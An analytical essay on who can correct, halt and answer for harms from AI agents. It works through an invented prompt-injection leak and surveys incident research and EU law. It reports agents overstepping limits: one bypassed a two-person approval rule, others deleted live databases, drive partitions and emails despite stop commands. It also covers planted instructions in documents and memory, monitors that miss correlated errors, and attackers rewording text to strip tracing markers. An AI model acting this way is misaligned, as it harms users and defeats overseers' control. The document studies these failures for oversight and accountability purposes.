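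Each trial would need to be a whole group of agents with its own server, because agents that share a message board influence one another. The 700 attackers in July therefore count as one trial. Five changes give 2⁵ = 32 combinations, so testing 20 groups of 1,000 agents for each would take 640,000 agent runs, some lasting days. A smaller version could change the whole environment at once, which would leave four combinations and 80,000 runs. It could separate the two readings but would not show which part of the environment mattered most.

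## Who has the power and the permission to correct each part

A company whose agents have just caused harm can't wait for 80,000 test runs before it changes anything, so it has to choose a correction while the cause is still uncertain. People disagree about where to make that correction. Some would correct the part where the harm originated, because a fault left in place may cause harm again elsewhere. Others would correct whichever part someone can change soonest, even if that part only failed to stop the harm.

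### Ability, permission, knowledge and time

To correct a part before it does harm, a person needs the technical ability and permission to change it, knowledge of the problem and enough time. In the office with the leaked file, these are spread across several people. An engineer at the model's developer could retrain the model, but she has never heard of the leak. An employee notices a strange message in the sent folder, but he can't change the mail settings. The administrator can change them, but she may have to ask the sales director before cutting off email to customers.

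An agent can also have ability without permission. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a December 2025 incident in which Amazon's coding agent Kiro worked on a bug with an engineer's elevated access. Amazon normally required two people to approve a change to a live system, but this access let the agent skip that step. Kiro deleted and recreated an environment, and a cloud service in mainland China went down for about 13 hours.

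The need for time is easy to state exactly. Counting from the first sign of trouble, let d be the time until somebody notices, p the time she needs to get permission, c the time the change takes to work, and T the time until the harm occurs. The correction prevents the harm only if

d + p + c < T

In another of Wang and colleagues' cases, a coding agent deleted a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds. It used an access token issued for managing web domains that also allowed deletion. Nobody could have noticed and intervened in that time, so the only useful correction had to be made beforehand, such as issuing a token that did not allow deletion.

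### Who can change the five conditions

The table applies these questions to the leaked file. The times are plausible guesses for an invented company that rents its model from a developer, and the model runs on the developer's servers.

| Part | Who can change it | How fast | Who benefits | What may break | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M: the model follows planted instructions | The model developer | Weeks or months | Everyone who gets the new version | Other abilities, and products built around the old version | Yes, while the old version is available |
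| S: the assistant may email outsiders | The company's administrator | Minutes | Everyone in the company | Ordinary email to customers | Yes |
| A: approval is off | The administrator, if the harness builder provides the setting | Minutes, or weeks if the builder must add it | Everyone in the company | Work slows, and tired reviewers may pass everything | Yes |
| D: the document carries the instruction | The document's owner | Minutes, once someone finds it | Everyone whose assistant reads it | Evidence of the attack | Yes, from a copy |
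| N: a saved note repeats the instruction | The user, or the harness builder if users can't edit notes | Minutes, once someone finds it | One user, or everyone who shares the memory | Useful notes deleted with it | Only from a backup |

The outside mail service controls none of these conditions, but it may be able to block the outsider's address or hold the message before delivery. The harness builder has more reach than the table suggests. If it ships the next version with approval on by default, it protects all its customers without waiting for a better model, though some administrators will turn approval off.

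Cleaning D and N is quick, but it destroys the material an investigator would need for a replay. The administrator should copy both first.

### When anyone can download the model

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can replace it for every customer or suspend an account that misuses it. If the developer publishes the weights for download, it loses most of this control. It can release a corrected version, but it can't make anyone install that version and can't recall the copies already in use. Someone with a copy can also retrain it, which may undo the developer's correction. For published weights, the first row of the table therefore changes from "the model developer" to "whoever runs this copy", and the correction benefits only the users of that copy instead of everyone.

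The company gains some power in exchange. It can keep the exact version that caused the leak and replay the episode, which the outside investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion could not do with OpenAI's research model. It can also try to repair M, as Yu and colleagues did with planted backdoors. An ordinary company probably lacks the staff for such work, so it would have permission to change the model but be unable to do it.

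Many customers use downloadable models through a hosting company. The host can stop serving a faulty version or suspend a customer, so it has some of the powers the developer gave up, but only over its own servers.

### Repair at the source or restriction of the deployment

Repairing the model at its source has the advantage that one repair reaches every product. But it is hard to say where the source is, because the leak depended on S and A as much as on M. In the Hugging Face intrusion, the fault in the weights may have originated earlier, in OpenAI's package server.

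Repairing a faulty system also doesn't correct what it has already produced. Wang and colleagues include the case of Lovable, whose agent builds web applications. The agent wrote an access check with reversed logic, which admitted the people it should have blocked. More than 170 applications went live with this flaw, and one of them exposed 18,697 user records. A better agent would protect the next application, but somebody would still have to correct each existing one.

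The alternative is to restrict the particular deployment, for instance by limiting what the agent may do or requiring approval at certain points. These restrictions work only if they are outside the agent's control, and Lemkin's written freeze was not. Amazon's two-person rule was a real barrier, but the agent had the access of someone who could get past it. A restriction can also be much broader than the problem. When Figma's design tool kept reproducing Apple's weather app, the company disabled the whole feature.

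For the leaked file, there is little reason to choose between the two corrections, because the administrator can turn on approval today while the developer works on the model for the next version. But turning on approval can remove the pressure to correct the model, because the company then has no more leaks to report and the developer may never learn that its model caused one. The company can reduce this problem by logging every email that a reviewer refuses and sending those cases to the developer.

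### Agents that users could not stop

Both kinds of correction can fail, so some people also want a power to halt the system from outside. The best collection of cases comes from Wang and colleagues, who searched two public databases of AI incidents with a total of 3,754 records. They searched by product name, by tag, and for the words "agent" and "bot" in titles, which gave 950 candidates after they removed duplicates. They excluded 255, for instance because the system wasn't an agent or had done no actual harm, which left 695 from 2016 to 2026. They also checked 280 of the records their search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the study. At that rate, the search missed more than 200 incidents, though none of the 23 needed a new category.

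Two of the researchers first described what had gone wrong between person and agent in 200 incidents. The team grouped these descriptions and revised the groups over more than sixteen rounds, ending with 12 types of failure. An incident can involve several types. The researchers also coded 453 incidents as low autonomy, where a person took part in each of the agent's contributions, and 242 as high autonomy, where the agent acted alone between a person's interventions. To test the coding, two of them independently coded the same 139 incidents. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.95 for autonomy and between 0.74 and 0.93 for the types of failure.

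Four of the types concern stopping or undoing what an agent does.

| Type of failure | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| The user has no easy way to pause, redirect or limit the agent | 45 | 36 |
| The failure is visible, but nobody has time to stop it | 6 | 54 |
| Someone tries to stop the agent or hand over to a person, and this fails | 25 | 17 |
| Nobody can undo the action or put it right | 22 | 20 |

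Lack of time appears in about 1 per cent of the low-autonomy incidents and 22 per cent of the others. This fits the condition above, because an agent that works alone can do harm before anybody looks. But the databases contain only incidents that became public, and the high-autonomy incidents are mostly recent, so the percentages don't measure how often such failures happen in use.

In several cases, the behaviour ended only when someone acted from outside the interaction. An Amazon Alexa in Germany began playing music at full volume at 2 am while its owner was out. He couldn't stop it from his phone, so the neighbours called the police, who went in and unplugged it. A director of AI alignment at Meta watched an agent called OpenClaw delete her emails and repeatedly told it to stop. It had permanently deleted more than 200 by the time she reached her computer and ended the program. In 2023,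 a journalist couldn't get Microsoft's Bing chatbot to stop declaring its love for him. Microsoft eventually addressed the problem by limiting the length of conversations, which he couldn't have done himself.

A stop command in a chat is one more message for the agent to interpret, whereas ending the program doesn't depend on the agent's response. Wang and colleagues argue that users need controls between full delegation and switching everything off, and that what users can see, stop and undo depends on the deployment's setup as well as the model. The incidents make this plausible but can't prove it, because they involve different models doing different tasks. The researchers rightly recommend testing it by varying the setup while keeping the model and task fixed.

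### Why the power to halt should sit outside

A company could ask a second AI system to watch the first and stop it when necessary. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, explains why this may give less protection than it seems to. The article concerns software security, where one family of models may write the code, defend it and test it. Let b be the chance that the first system makes a certain error in a given situation, and t the chance that the checker misses that error. Averaged over all situations, the chance that an error gets past both is

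P(escape) = E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t)

E means the average. The last term, the covariance, is positive if the checker tends to miss errors in the same situations where the first system tends to make them.

Suppose that half of an assistant's tasks are easy and half are hard. It gets 2 per cent of the easy tasks wrong, and the checker misses 10 per cent of those errors. It gets 18 per cent of the hard tasks wrong, and the checker misses 50 per cent of those errors. Errors therefore go unnoticed in 0.2 per cent of easy tasks and 9 per cent of hard tasks, which is 4.6 per cent of all tasks. A manager who multiplied the average error rate for the two kinds of task, 10 per cent, by the average miss rate, 30 per cent, would expect only 3 per cent.

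Systems that share a model or training data are likely to find the same situations hard, which raises the covariance. Ghanem cites measurements that support this for pairs of systems, but says that nobody has yet measured it across all three security roles. Fixed rules, program-analysis tools and different models can provide independent checks for the errors they cover, so Ghanem doesn't conclude that people must check everything. Ghanem does argue that people should keep the last-resort power to halt the system, because an attack or a shared fault might have compromised every check inside it.

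This is a good reason to keep the off switch away from the agent, but a person may still be too slow to use it. Ghanem's criteria for deciding how much autonomy to allow include reversibility and time-criticality. By those criteria, the nine-second deletion needed a fixed limit on the agent's access, because a person with an off switch would have been too late. In the case of the runaway inbox, the owner could see the damage as it happened, so a working off switch would have saved most of the emails.

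### Authority without a fallback, and ability without authority

Halting a system can itself do harm if people depend on it. *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026), a review of research on national control over AI, offers two useful ideas here. "Authoritative corrigibility" concerns whether evidence of a problem can reach a body with the power to demand a response and carry out a correction. "Retained option value" concerns whether a workable alternative still exists, given the technology, contracts and organisation.

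An institution may have only the power or only the permission to correct an AI system. For example, a benefits office might dismiss its clerks and pay claimants through an AI system. If the minister hears about wrongful refusals, they have the authority to order the system off, but there is no safe fallback and nobody would get paid. A hospital's engineers, on the other hand, might know how to correct a faulty triage system and have the old paper procedure ready, but lack the authority to act because the contract reserves all changes to the supplier. Their evidence then helps only if it reaches someone who can make the supplier act.

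Tran describes two ways the first problem occurs in practice. A regulator may have strong legal powers but too few qualified staff to use them. A government may have jurisdiction over a public service but be unable to leave its cloud provider without rewriting applications, moving large datasets and retraining staff. Published national indicators of AI capacity mostly don't measure whether correction works or exit is feasible, so an organisation would have to test its own fallback, for example by running without the AI system for a day.

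An authority may also cover only some of a system's deployments. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares several existing arrangements for governing AI. American courts use statistical tools to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. Engineers could retrain or replace these tools fairly easily, and Wisconsin's supreme court restricted one of them to an advisory role. But no single authority covers every place that uses them, so a correction in one state may leave the others unchanged. The US Food and Drug Administration has much wider reach over medical devices that use AI. It can issue recalls, require new labelling and withdraw a product's authorisation, though a hospital may not have another device to use.

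### Finding the agent's owner

Someone outside the company may see the harm first and not know whose agent caused it. In July, Hugging Face shut out its intruders before anyone had connected them to OpenAI. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) explains that the victim sees the messages or network traffic but not the account behind them. The company that hosts the model has records of every model call and the account that made it, but it can't tell which session did the damage.

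In their solution, an authorised body, such as a platform's abuse team or the police, puts a recognisable marker into material that the agent will read and notes the time. The body then asks model hosts to search their records from around that time. A host that finds the marker can identify the account and warn its owner, slow the agent down, or suspend it.

The simplest marker is an unusual string, such as an invented case number. In tests with owners who weren't trying to hide, Chocron and colleagues recovered every string they had placed in a conversation or a server's response. Ordinary processing can remove a string, for example when the agent summarises a web page before the model sees it. A dishonest owner can also remove it by having another program reword everything. The researchers therefore also tested markers based on meaning or style, such as a caller's mood combined with a certain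 topic. They secretly chose five such properties from a list of 30 and counted a conversation as a match if a detector found at least three of the five. This identified 96.4 per cent of the marked conversations and wrongly matched 1.5 per cent of the others.

If 10,000 unrelated conversations on a busy host fall within the time window, about 150 will match by mistake. Requiring six of nine properties to appear reduced false matches to 0.20 per cent, or about 20 conversations, but the method then found only 79 per cent of the marked conversations. The host should therefore treat a match as a reason to investigate the account before suspending anyone.

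An owner who knows the list of possible properties can rewrite each one that appears. With five properties, this attack reduced detection from 96.4 to 19.2 per cent. In a separate test with nine properties, 84.7 per cent of conversations remained identifiable after the same attack. The attack also removed 28 per cent of the names and 27 per cent of the numbers from the messages, which would make a scam harder to run.

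The researchers worked with synthetic conversations, stored web pages and hacking exercises, so no commercial host has yet shown that the search works on its live records. A host also can't search records it has agreed not to keep. The method doesn't cover agents whose owners run a downloaded model on their own machines. No model host can shut down such an agent, and its victim has to rely on ordinary investigation.

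### Preventing the next harm and repairing this one

If the company corrects all five conditions, the next planted instruction will do nothing, but the outsider will still have the file. The changes in every blocking set are made before the run, so none of them repairs the leak. Repairing it involves different people and different actions. The company can ask the outsider to delete the file, though it can't check that he has. If the file contains passwords, the company can change them and make the leak harmless. If it contains medical records, the people named in it need to know, and whether the company owes them compensation is a matter of liability.

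Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, studied what makes a good repair. They had a language model write 775 stories in which an agent does harm, along with possible recovery plans. Twenty people first compared plans and explained their choices, and the researchers used their answers to identify eight qualities, including speed, thoroughness and avoiding new harm. In all, 230 people then rated 1,130 pairs of plans. They tended to prefer quick, narrowly targeted plans to thorough or long-term ones, but they disagreed a great deal. Agreement between two people judging the same pair, again corrected for chance, was only 0.15.

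The researchers trained a small model on these judgements and used it to choose among ten plans from an agent. They tested this on 50 tasks on a simulated desktop, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the agent. People comparing complete recoveries preferred this version to the plain agent about 67 per cent of the time, a lead of 120 points on a chess-style rating scale. When a general model chose the plan instead, using a written list of the eight qualities, people preferred the result to the plain agent about 61 per cent of the time, a lead of 75 points.

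One of the tasks closely resembles the case of the leaked file. An agent posted a spreadsheet of sensitive employee data in a public chat channel instead of a private one. In the recovery, it deletes the message, checks that only the accounting team can open the spreadsheet, posts it in the right channel and explains the mistake. This prevents further exposure, but a colleague who has already read the data will still know it. The ratings measure which recovery observers preferred, and none of them had suffered the harm. Li and colleagues also assume that the harm has already been detected, and they acknowledge that some damage is irreversible.

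### What a rewind can restore

Software engineers have long dealt with mistakes by returning to a saved version. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapts this to agents. Before each decision the model makes, the system saves the agent's context, meaning what the model has read and written so far, along with the files in its workspace. An agent that gets stuck can choose an earlier point and write a summary of what it has learned. The system then restores the context and files from that point and adds the summary to the context.

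On 82 long engineering tasks with GPT-5.4, this raised the completion rate from 62.2 to 87.8 per cent. In a test on the same 50 failed runs, agents that could rewind completed 30 per cent, compared with 8 per cent for agents that carried on from the failed state. Removing parts of the system had large effects.

| What happens when the agent is stuck | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| It carries on without a rewind | 62.2% |
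| The system restores context and files and adds the summary | 87.8% |
| The system restores the files but not the context | 65.9% |
| The system restores both but adds no summary | 51.2% |
| The system restores the context but not the files | 43.9% |

Restoring the context alone was worse than having no rewind, probably because the agent then remembered the files as they were before changes that were still in place. An administrator who clears an assistant's memory after an incident but leaves its files alone could create the same mismatch.

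These results measure completed tasks, not repaired harm. The rewind covers only the workspace, and Zhuang and colleagues say it can't undo network requests or calls to outside services. If the office assistant rewound to the moment before it sent the file, its notes and documents would be restored, but the email would stay in the outsider's inbox. The restored context would contain no record of the email unless the assistant had mentioned it in the summary. Without that record, the assistant might tell an investigator that it had sent nothing, or send the file again.

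Files an agent has access to can be just as hard to recover. Wang and colleagues describe a user who asked Google's Antigravity agent to clear one project's cache. The agent instead deleted an entire drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the data mostly failed. The agent that removed a stranger from the waiting list for a gym class couldn't put that person back either.

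Whether anyone can undo an action therefore depends largely on what the agent had permission to do. The company could require its assistant to move files to a recycle bin instead of deleting them, and keep backups under a separate account that the assistant can't use. For email, it could hold every outgoing message for ten minutes. The hold adds ten minutes to T in the condition d + p + c < T, and may give an employee enough time to notice the confidential file and cancel the message.

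## Who must answer for the harm

Suppose the company had no hold on its outgoing email, and the leaked file contained its employees' medical records. The outsider publishes them. The employees will want to know who is responsible, and "responsible" could mean four things.

A person contributes causally to a harm if something she did helped produce it. She deserves moral blame if she also acted wrongly, given what she knew and could have done. She is legally liable if a court or regulator can make her pay or punish her. She has a duty to repair if she ought to help put things right, even if no court would make her.

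Causal responsibility, blame and the duty to help can fall on different people. Whoever planted the instruction deserves most of the blame, but the company may never find them. An administrator who switched off approval because the sales director ordered it contributed to the harm but may deserve little blame. The company owes its employees a warning and some help even if none of its staff did anything wrong. The numerical degree of responsibility measures only causal contribution, so it can't be used to decide who should pay.

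### When nobody seems to be responsible

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines can leave nobody to blame. He starts from the ordinary view that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control it. A learning machine acts on rules that came from its training and experience. Its maker didn't write those rules, and its operator can't fully foresee their effects. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control to be responsible in the usual way.

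The argument partly fits the leaked file. Nobody at the model's developer wrote a rule that the model should obey planted instructions, but developers have known about this weakness for years. A dog's owner can't predict who it will bite, but if she knows that it bites, she can keep it on a lead. The gap is therefore widest for behaviour that nobody has seen before. OpenAI's staff had already seen a message board before the one in the Hugging Face intrusion, so that behaviour was not new.

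The political theorist Dennis Thompson described another difficulty in 1980, the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996. In such cases, enough knowledge and control may exist but be split among different people, as they were between OpenAI's on-call staff and its incident-response leaders before the intrusion.

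People may also blame someone who had very little control. Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" (*Moral Crumple Zones*, 2019), because the person absorbs the blame as the front of a car absorbs a collision. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew stalled the aircraft. Elish argues that people who blame the pilots overlook how automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand and then suddenly returned control to them. The equivalent in the office would be a reviewer who has to approve 300 emails a day and passes the one with the medical records.

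More than one party can be responsible for the same harm, and we can hold them responsible without deciding which minimal set was the real explanation. People take on duties with a role, and others can hold them to those duties if they had the power to fulfil them. The company chose to give one assistant both confidential files and outgoing email, so it should answer for that combination even though it can't retrain the model. The developer should answer for how it tested the model and what it told customers.

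This reply works well for liability and the duty to repair, but is less convincing for blame. If everyone did their job reasonably and the file still leaked, the employees may get compensation but will have nobody to blame, which is the gap Matthias described. A person's control also matters as much as their role. The reviewer had a role, but holding her to it without giving her time to read the emails would only create another crumple zone.

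### Roles under the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, assigns many duties by role. A provider develops an AI system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for non-private purposes. In the office case, the harness builder is the provider of the assistant, the model developer is the provider of a general-purpose model, and the company is the deployer.

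These roles can change. Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, point out that a deployer that makes significant modifications may become a provider as well. Article 25 of the Act sets the conditions for high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants. Another party becomes the provider if it does any of the following:

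- puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
- substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk;
- changes the purpose of some other system so that it becomes high-risk.

A modification is substantial if the original provider did not plan for it when assessing the system and it affects compliance with the Act or changes the system's purpose. The original provider must then give the new provider the information it needs, unless the original provider had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one.

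The duties to correct a high-risk system roughly match what each party can do. A provider that has reason to think its system breaks the rules must immediately repair, withdraw, disable or recall it, and inform deployers. A deployer must monitor the system and, if it finds a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, stop using the system and tell the provider and the authorities.

None of these duties for high-risk systems apply yet. The European Union postponed them in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law firm Cuatrecasas summarises the new dates in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

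| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as recruitment and education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |

The European Commission can already demand information from a model developer, evaluate a model, and require the developer to reduce a serious systemic risk. It can also restrict or recall a model, and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

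The Omnibus also affects who supervises the assistant. According to its preamble, the European Commission's AI Office will generally supervise a system if the same corporate group developed both the system and its model. If an independent firm built the harness, a national authority supervises the assistant while the Commission supervises the model. A leak that depends on both the model's tendency and a missing approval step could then involve two authorities, each with power over only one of those causes.

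The Act offers little help with the leaked file. An assistant isn't high-risk merely because it reads documents and writes email, so the duties of correction wouldn't apply to it even after December 2027. But if the company had the assistant rank job applicants, the company would probably become the provider under Article 25 and have to test and document a system whose model it can't inspect.

It is less clear whether switching off approval in a high-risk system would count as a substantial modification. A builder that offers the setting presumably planned for customers to use it. No court has decided this, and none is likely to until the duties apply.

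### Compensation for a defective product

The AI Act doesn't give the employees a right to compensation, but the EU's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), does deal with compensation. Manufacturers are liable for harm from defective products even if nobody was careless, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. The injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link. A responsibility gap of the kind Matthias described therefore need not prevent compensation.

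The directive treats software as a product, including AI and software that runs on the supplier's own servers. It also reduces the problem of many hands. If a faulty component makes the whole product defective, the injured person can claim the full amount from the manufacturer of either the component or the product, and the two manufacturers can divide the cost afterwards. The component's manufacturer is not liable if the fault came from the design of the larger product or from instructions given by that product's manufacturer.

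A manufacturer remains responsible for a product after selling it for as long as it keeps control of the product, which includes being able to supply updates. It can therefore be liable for failing to supply a security update that the product needed to stay safe. A harness builder that runs the assistant on its own servers would keep control for as long as it offered the service.

Injured people rarely have the logs or technical knowledge to prove what went wrong inside an AI system. If their claim is plausible, they can ask a court to make the defendant disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The defendant can try to rebut these presumptions. Courts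 have yet to decide what happens if a supplier has already deleted the logs under an ordinary 30-day policy.

Even so, the directive offers little compensation for the leak. Only individuals can claim, so the company can't recover its own losses. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data, with exceptions for property and data in professional use. The assistant sent an outsider a copy of the file but did not destroy the original. An employee who developed depression after the publication might have a claim, but one who was only embarrassed would not. The employees probably have a better claim against the company under the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, if it failed to secure their records properly.

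The result would be different if the planted instruction had made the assistant erase an employee's family photographs from his laptop. He could claim compensation for the lost data from the harness builder and the model developer, and the attacker's part in the harm wouldn't by itself reduce what they owed him. A court would have to decide whether the assistant was less safe than people are entitled to expect, which would be hard if competing models also follow some planted instructions. The builder might argue that nobody could have discovered the defect when it released the product, but this defence would be weak because the problem is well known.

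The directive applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date in May from 9 December. Older products stay under the previous rules. According to the directive's preamble, an update that substantially modifies a product can count as a new release, but courts will have to decide how large the update must be.

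Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December. In late summer, the law firm Reed Smith reported in *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so and twelve states had drafts. Seven more had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company. The national versions may also differ. Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which could make the presumptions easier to obtain.

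### What users agree to

The company can't claim under the directive, so its position depends heavily on its contract with the harness builder. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) examined 14 terms of service and related documents for nine AI coding tools, as they stood in February 2026. Two researchers coded the clauses independently and discussed doubtful cases until they agreed.

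In general, users own what an AI tool produces and are responsible for checking it. Under Anthropic's consumer terms, users accept both the text its software writes and the actions it takes at their own risk, and the company caps its total liability at the greater of $100 or the amount the user paid. Replit's terms require users to compensate Replit for losses it suffers from their use of the platform, so if an agent deleted data belonging to a user's customer and the customer sued Replit, the user might have to pay.

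OpenAI offers business customers some protection against claims about what its models produce. Customers lose this protection if they "disabled, ignored, or did not use any relevant citation, filtering or safety features". A similar clause in the office assistant's contract could leave the company unprotected once its administrator switched off approval.

Treude argues that these terms suit a tool that suggests code for a person to read, but fit less well when an agent plans and carries out many changes by itself. The more an agent does, the harder its work is for the user to check. A contract can therefore create a crumple zone by requiring the user to review more than she realistically can. The study covers only some of the available tools, mixes consumer and business terms, and examines the wording of contracts but not how courts enforce them.

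A contract can't remove the rights of people who never agreed to it. The employees in the file did not accept the harness builder's terms, and under the Product Liability Directive a manufacturer can't use a contract to exclude its liability to an injured person. The builder and the model developer can still agree, within limits, which of them will reimburse the other, and that agreement may matter more to them than the court's judgment.

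### Who had which role in 1,901 incidents

Before anyone can apply these rules, they must work out who held each role. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, did this for 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases. To find out whether companies had warned investors about the kinds of harm their systems caused, they compared the incidents with the companies' mandatory filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. For 1,901 incidents, they had filings from both before and after the harm.

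The codebook uses the AI Act's definitions of provider and deployer. It adds a third position, the upstream provider, which supplied the part of the system that failed or through which the harm occurred. The coder must name that part before naming its supplier, because the product named in the headline may not be the part that failed.

These labels describe positions and don't assign blame. In April 2026, hackers tricked Meta's AI support assistant into giving them access to other people's Instagram accounts. Allmendinger and colleagues recorded Meta as both provider and deployer. One of the databases had also listed the hackers as deployers, but they had exploited a system that Meta ran.

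In half of the 1,901 incidents, the company's filings did not mention that type of harm before or after. Companies reported fewer than 2 per cent of the incidents themselves. Companies that only provided the system had warned investors about the type of harm beforehand in 58 per cent of cases, compared with 38 per cent for those that both provided and deployed it and 24 per cent for those that only deployed it. Deployers may know less about the risks of systems they buy, but the comparison can't show this because the groups involve different companies and different harms.

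Most of the analysis leaves out component suppliers. When Allmendinger and colleagues added them, the number of incidents rose by 53, and the share with no disclosure went from 50.0 to 50.1 per cent. This doesn't mean that suppliers seldom matter, because the study covers only companies that file with the commission, so it left out OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest suppliers of models.

Claude Opus 5.5, a language model, assigned the labels. On 100 incidents, its chance-corrected agreement with a human coder was 0.92 across the labels. Its agreement with a smaller Claude model was 0.86 to 0.92 for providers and 0.66 to 0.84 for deployers. Two models from one company may make the same mistakes, so the comparison with the human is better evidence. The list of agreement figures omits component suppliers, probably the hardest of the three to identify.

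The labels also depend on what journalists reported. When a robot in an Amazon warehouse punctured a can of bear repellent in 2018, 24 workers went to hospital. The record lists Amazon as the deployer but the provider as unknown, because the reports did not name the robot's maker. Of the 3,828 incidents of deliberate misuse in the full collection, 1,706 list neither a provider nor a deployer. Press coverage is also skewed towards large companies and English-speaking countries. The labels do not establish who was liable, especially as the codebook counts harms only alleged in a lawsuit.

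### Whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that whoever could have avoided an accident most cheaply should bear its cost. That party then has a reason to prevent accidents whenever prevention costs less than the harm. Because the rule is meant to prevent future accidents, nobody has to decide who was the main cause of a past one.

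Suppose a leak costs €500,000 and each company that uses the office assistant has a 2 per cent chance of one each year. The expected loss is 0.02 × €500,000 = €10,000 per company per year. Suppose also that any one of these measures would prevent the leak:

| Who acts | Measure | Cost per year | Companies protected | Cost per company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Pays someone to review emails | €6,000 | 1 | €6,000 |
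| The harness builder | Blocks confidential attachments | €500,000 | 500 | €1,000 |
| The model developer | Retrains and tests the model | €20 million | 10,000 | €2,000 |

Every measure costs less than the expected loss, and the harness builder's is the cheapest. If the developer's model served 50,000 such companies, the developer's measure would fall to €400 per company, and the developer should be liable instead. Liability therefore depends on how many users benefit from the same repair, as well as on where the fault lies.

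The rule works less well if the cheapest avoider can't see inside a supplier's component. Let q be the harness builder's own estimate of the yearly chance of a leak. If it is liable, it saves money by adding the block only if

q × €500,000 > €1,000

which means that q must be above 0.2 per cent. The builder can test the model only from outside, and may see no leaks in its tests. If it estimates the chance at 0.1 per cent, it expects to pay €500 per company and leaves out the block, although the true chance is 2 per cent. The builder will pay for the leaks when they come, but its liability will not have prevented them. The developer may also change the model without telling the builder, so even a good estimate can go out of date.

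A supporter of the rule could answer that liability gives the builder a reason to demand information from the developer or to buy from someone else. That takes bargaining power, which a small firm may lack when only a few developers offer a suitable model. The law can help by requiring suppliers to share the information. Article 25 requires a supplier of a component for a high-risk system to agree in writing to give the system's provider the information and technical access the provider needs, with an exception for some open-source components. The office assistant isn't high-risk, so its builder would have to negotiate for the same information and access.

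Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff revised the test in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (1972). They would hold liable whoever can best compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them and act on the result. That may rule out a builder that can't judge the model, but it doesn't clearly make the developer liable. Raman and colleagues, writing about unfair treatment by AI systems, note that providers have little insight into how their choices affect later uses, while deployers are closer to the people affected. The model developer can measure how often its model follows planted instructions, but only the company knows which files are confidential and what a leak would cost. Each needs information from the other to make the comparison.
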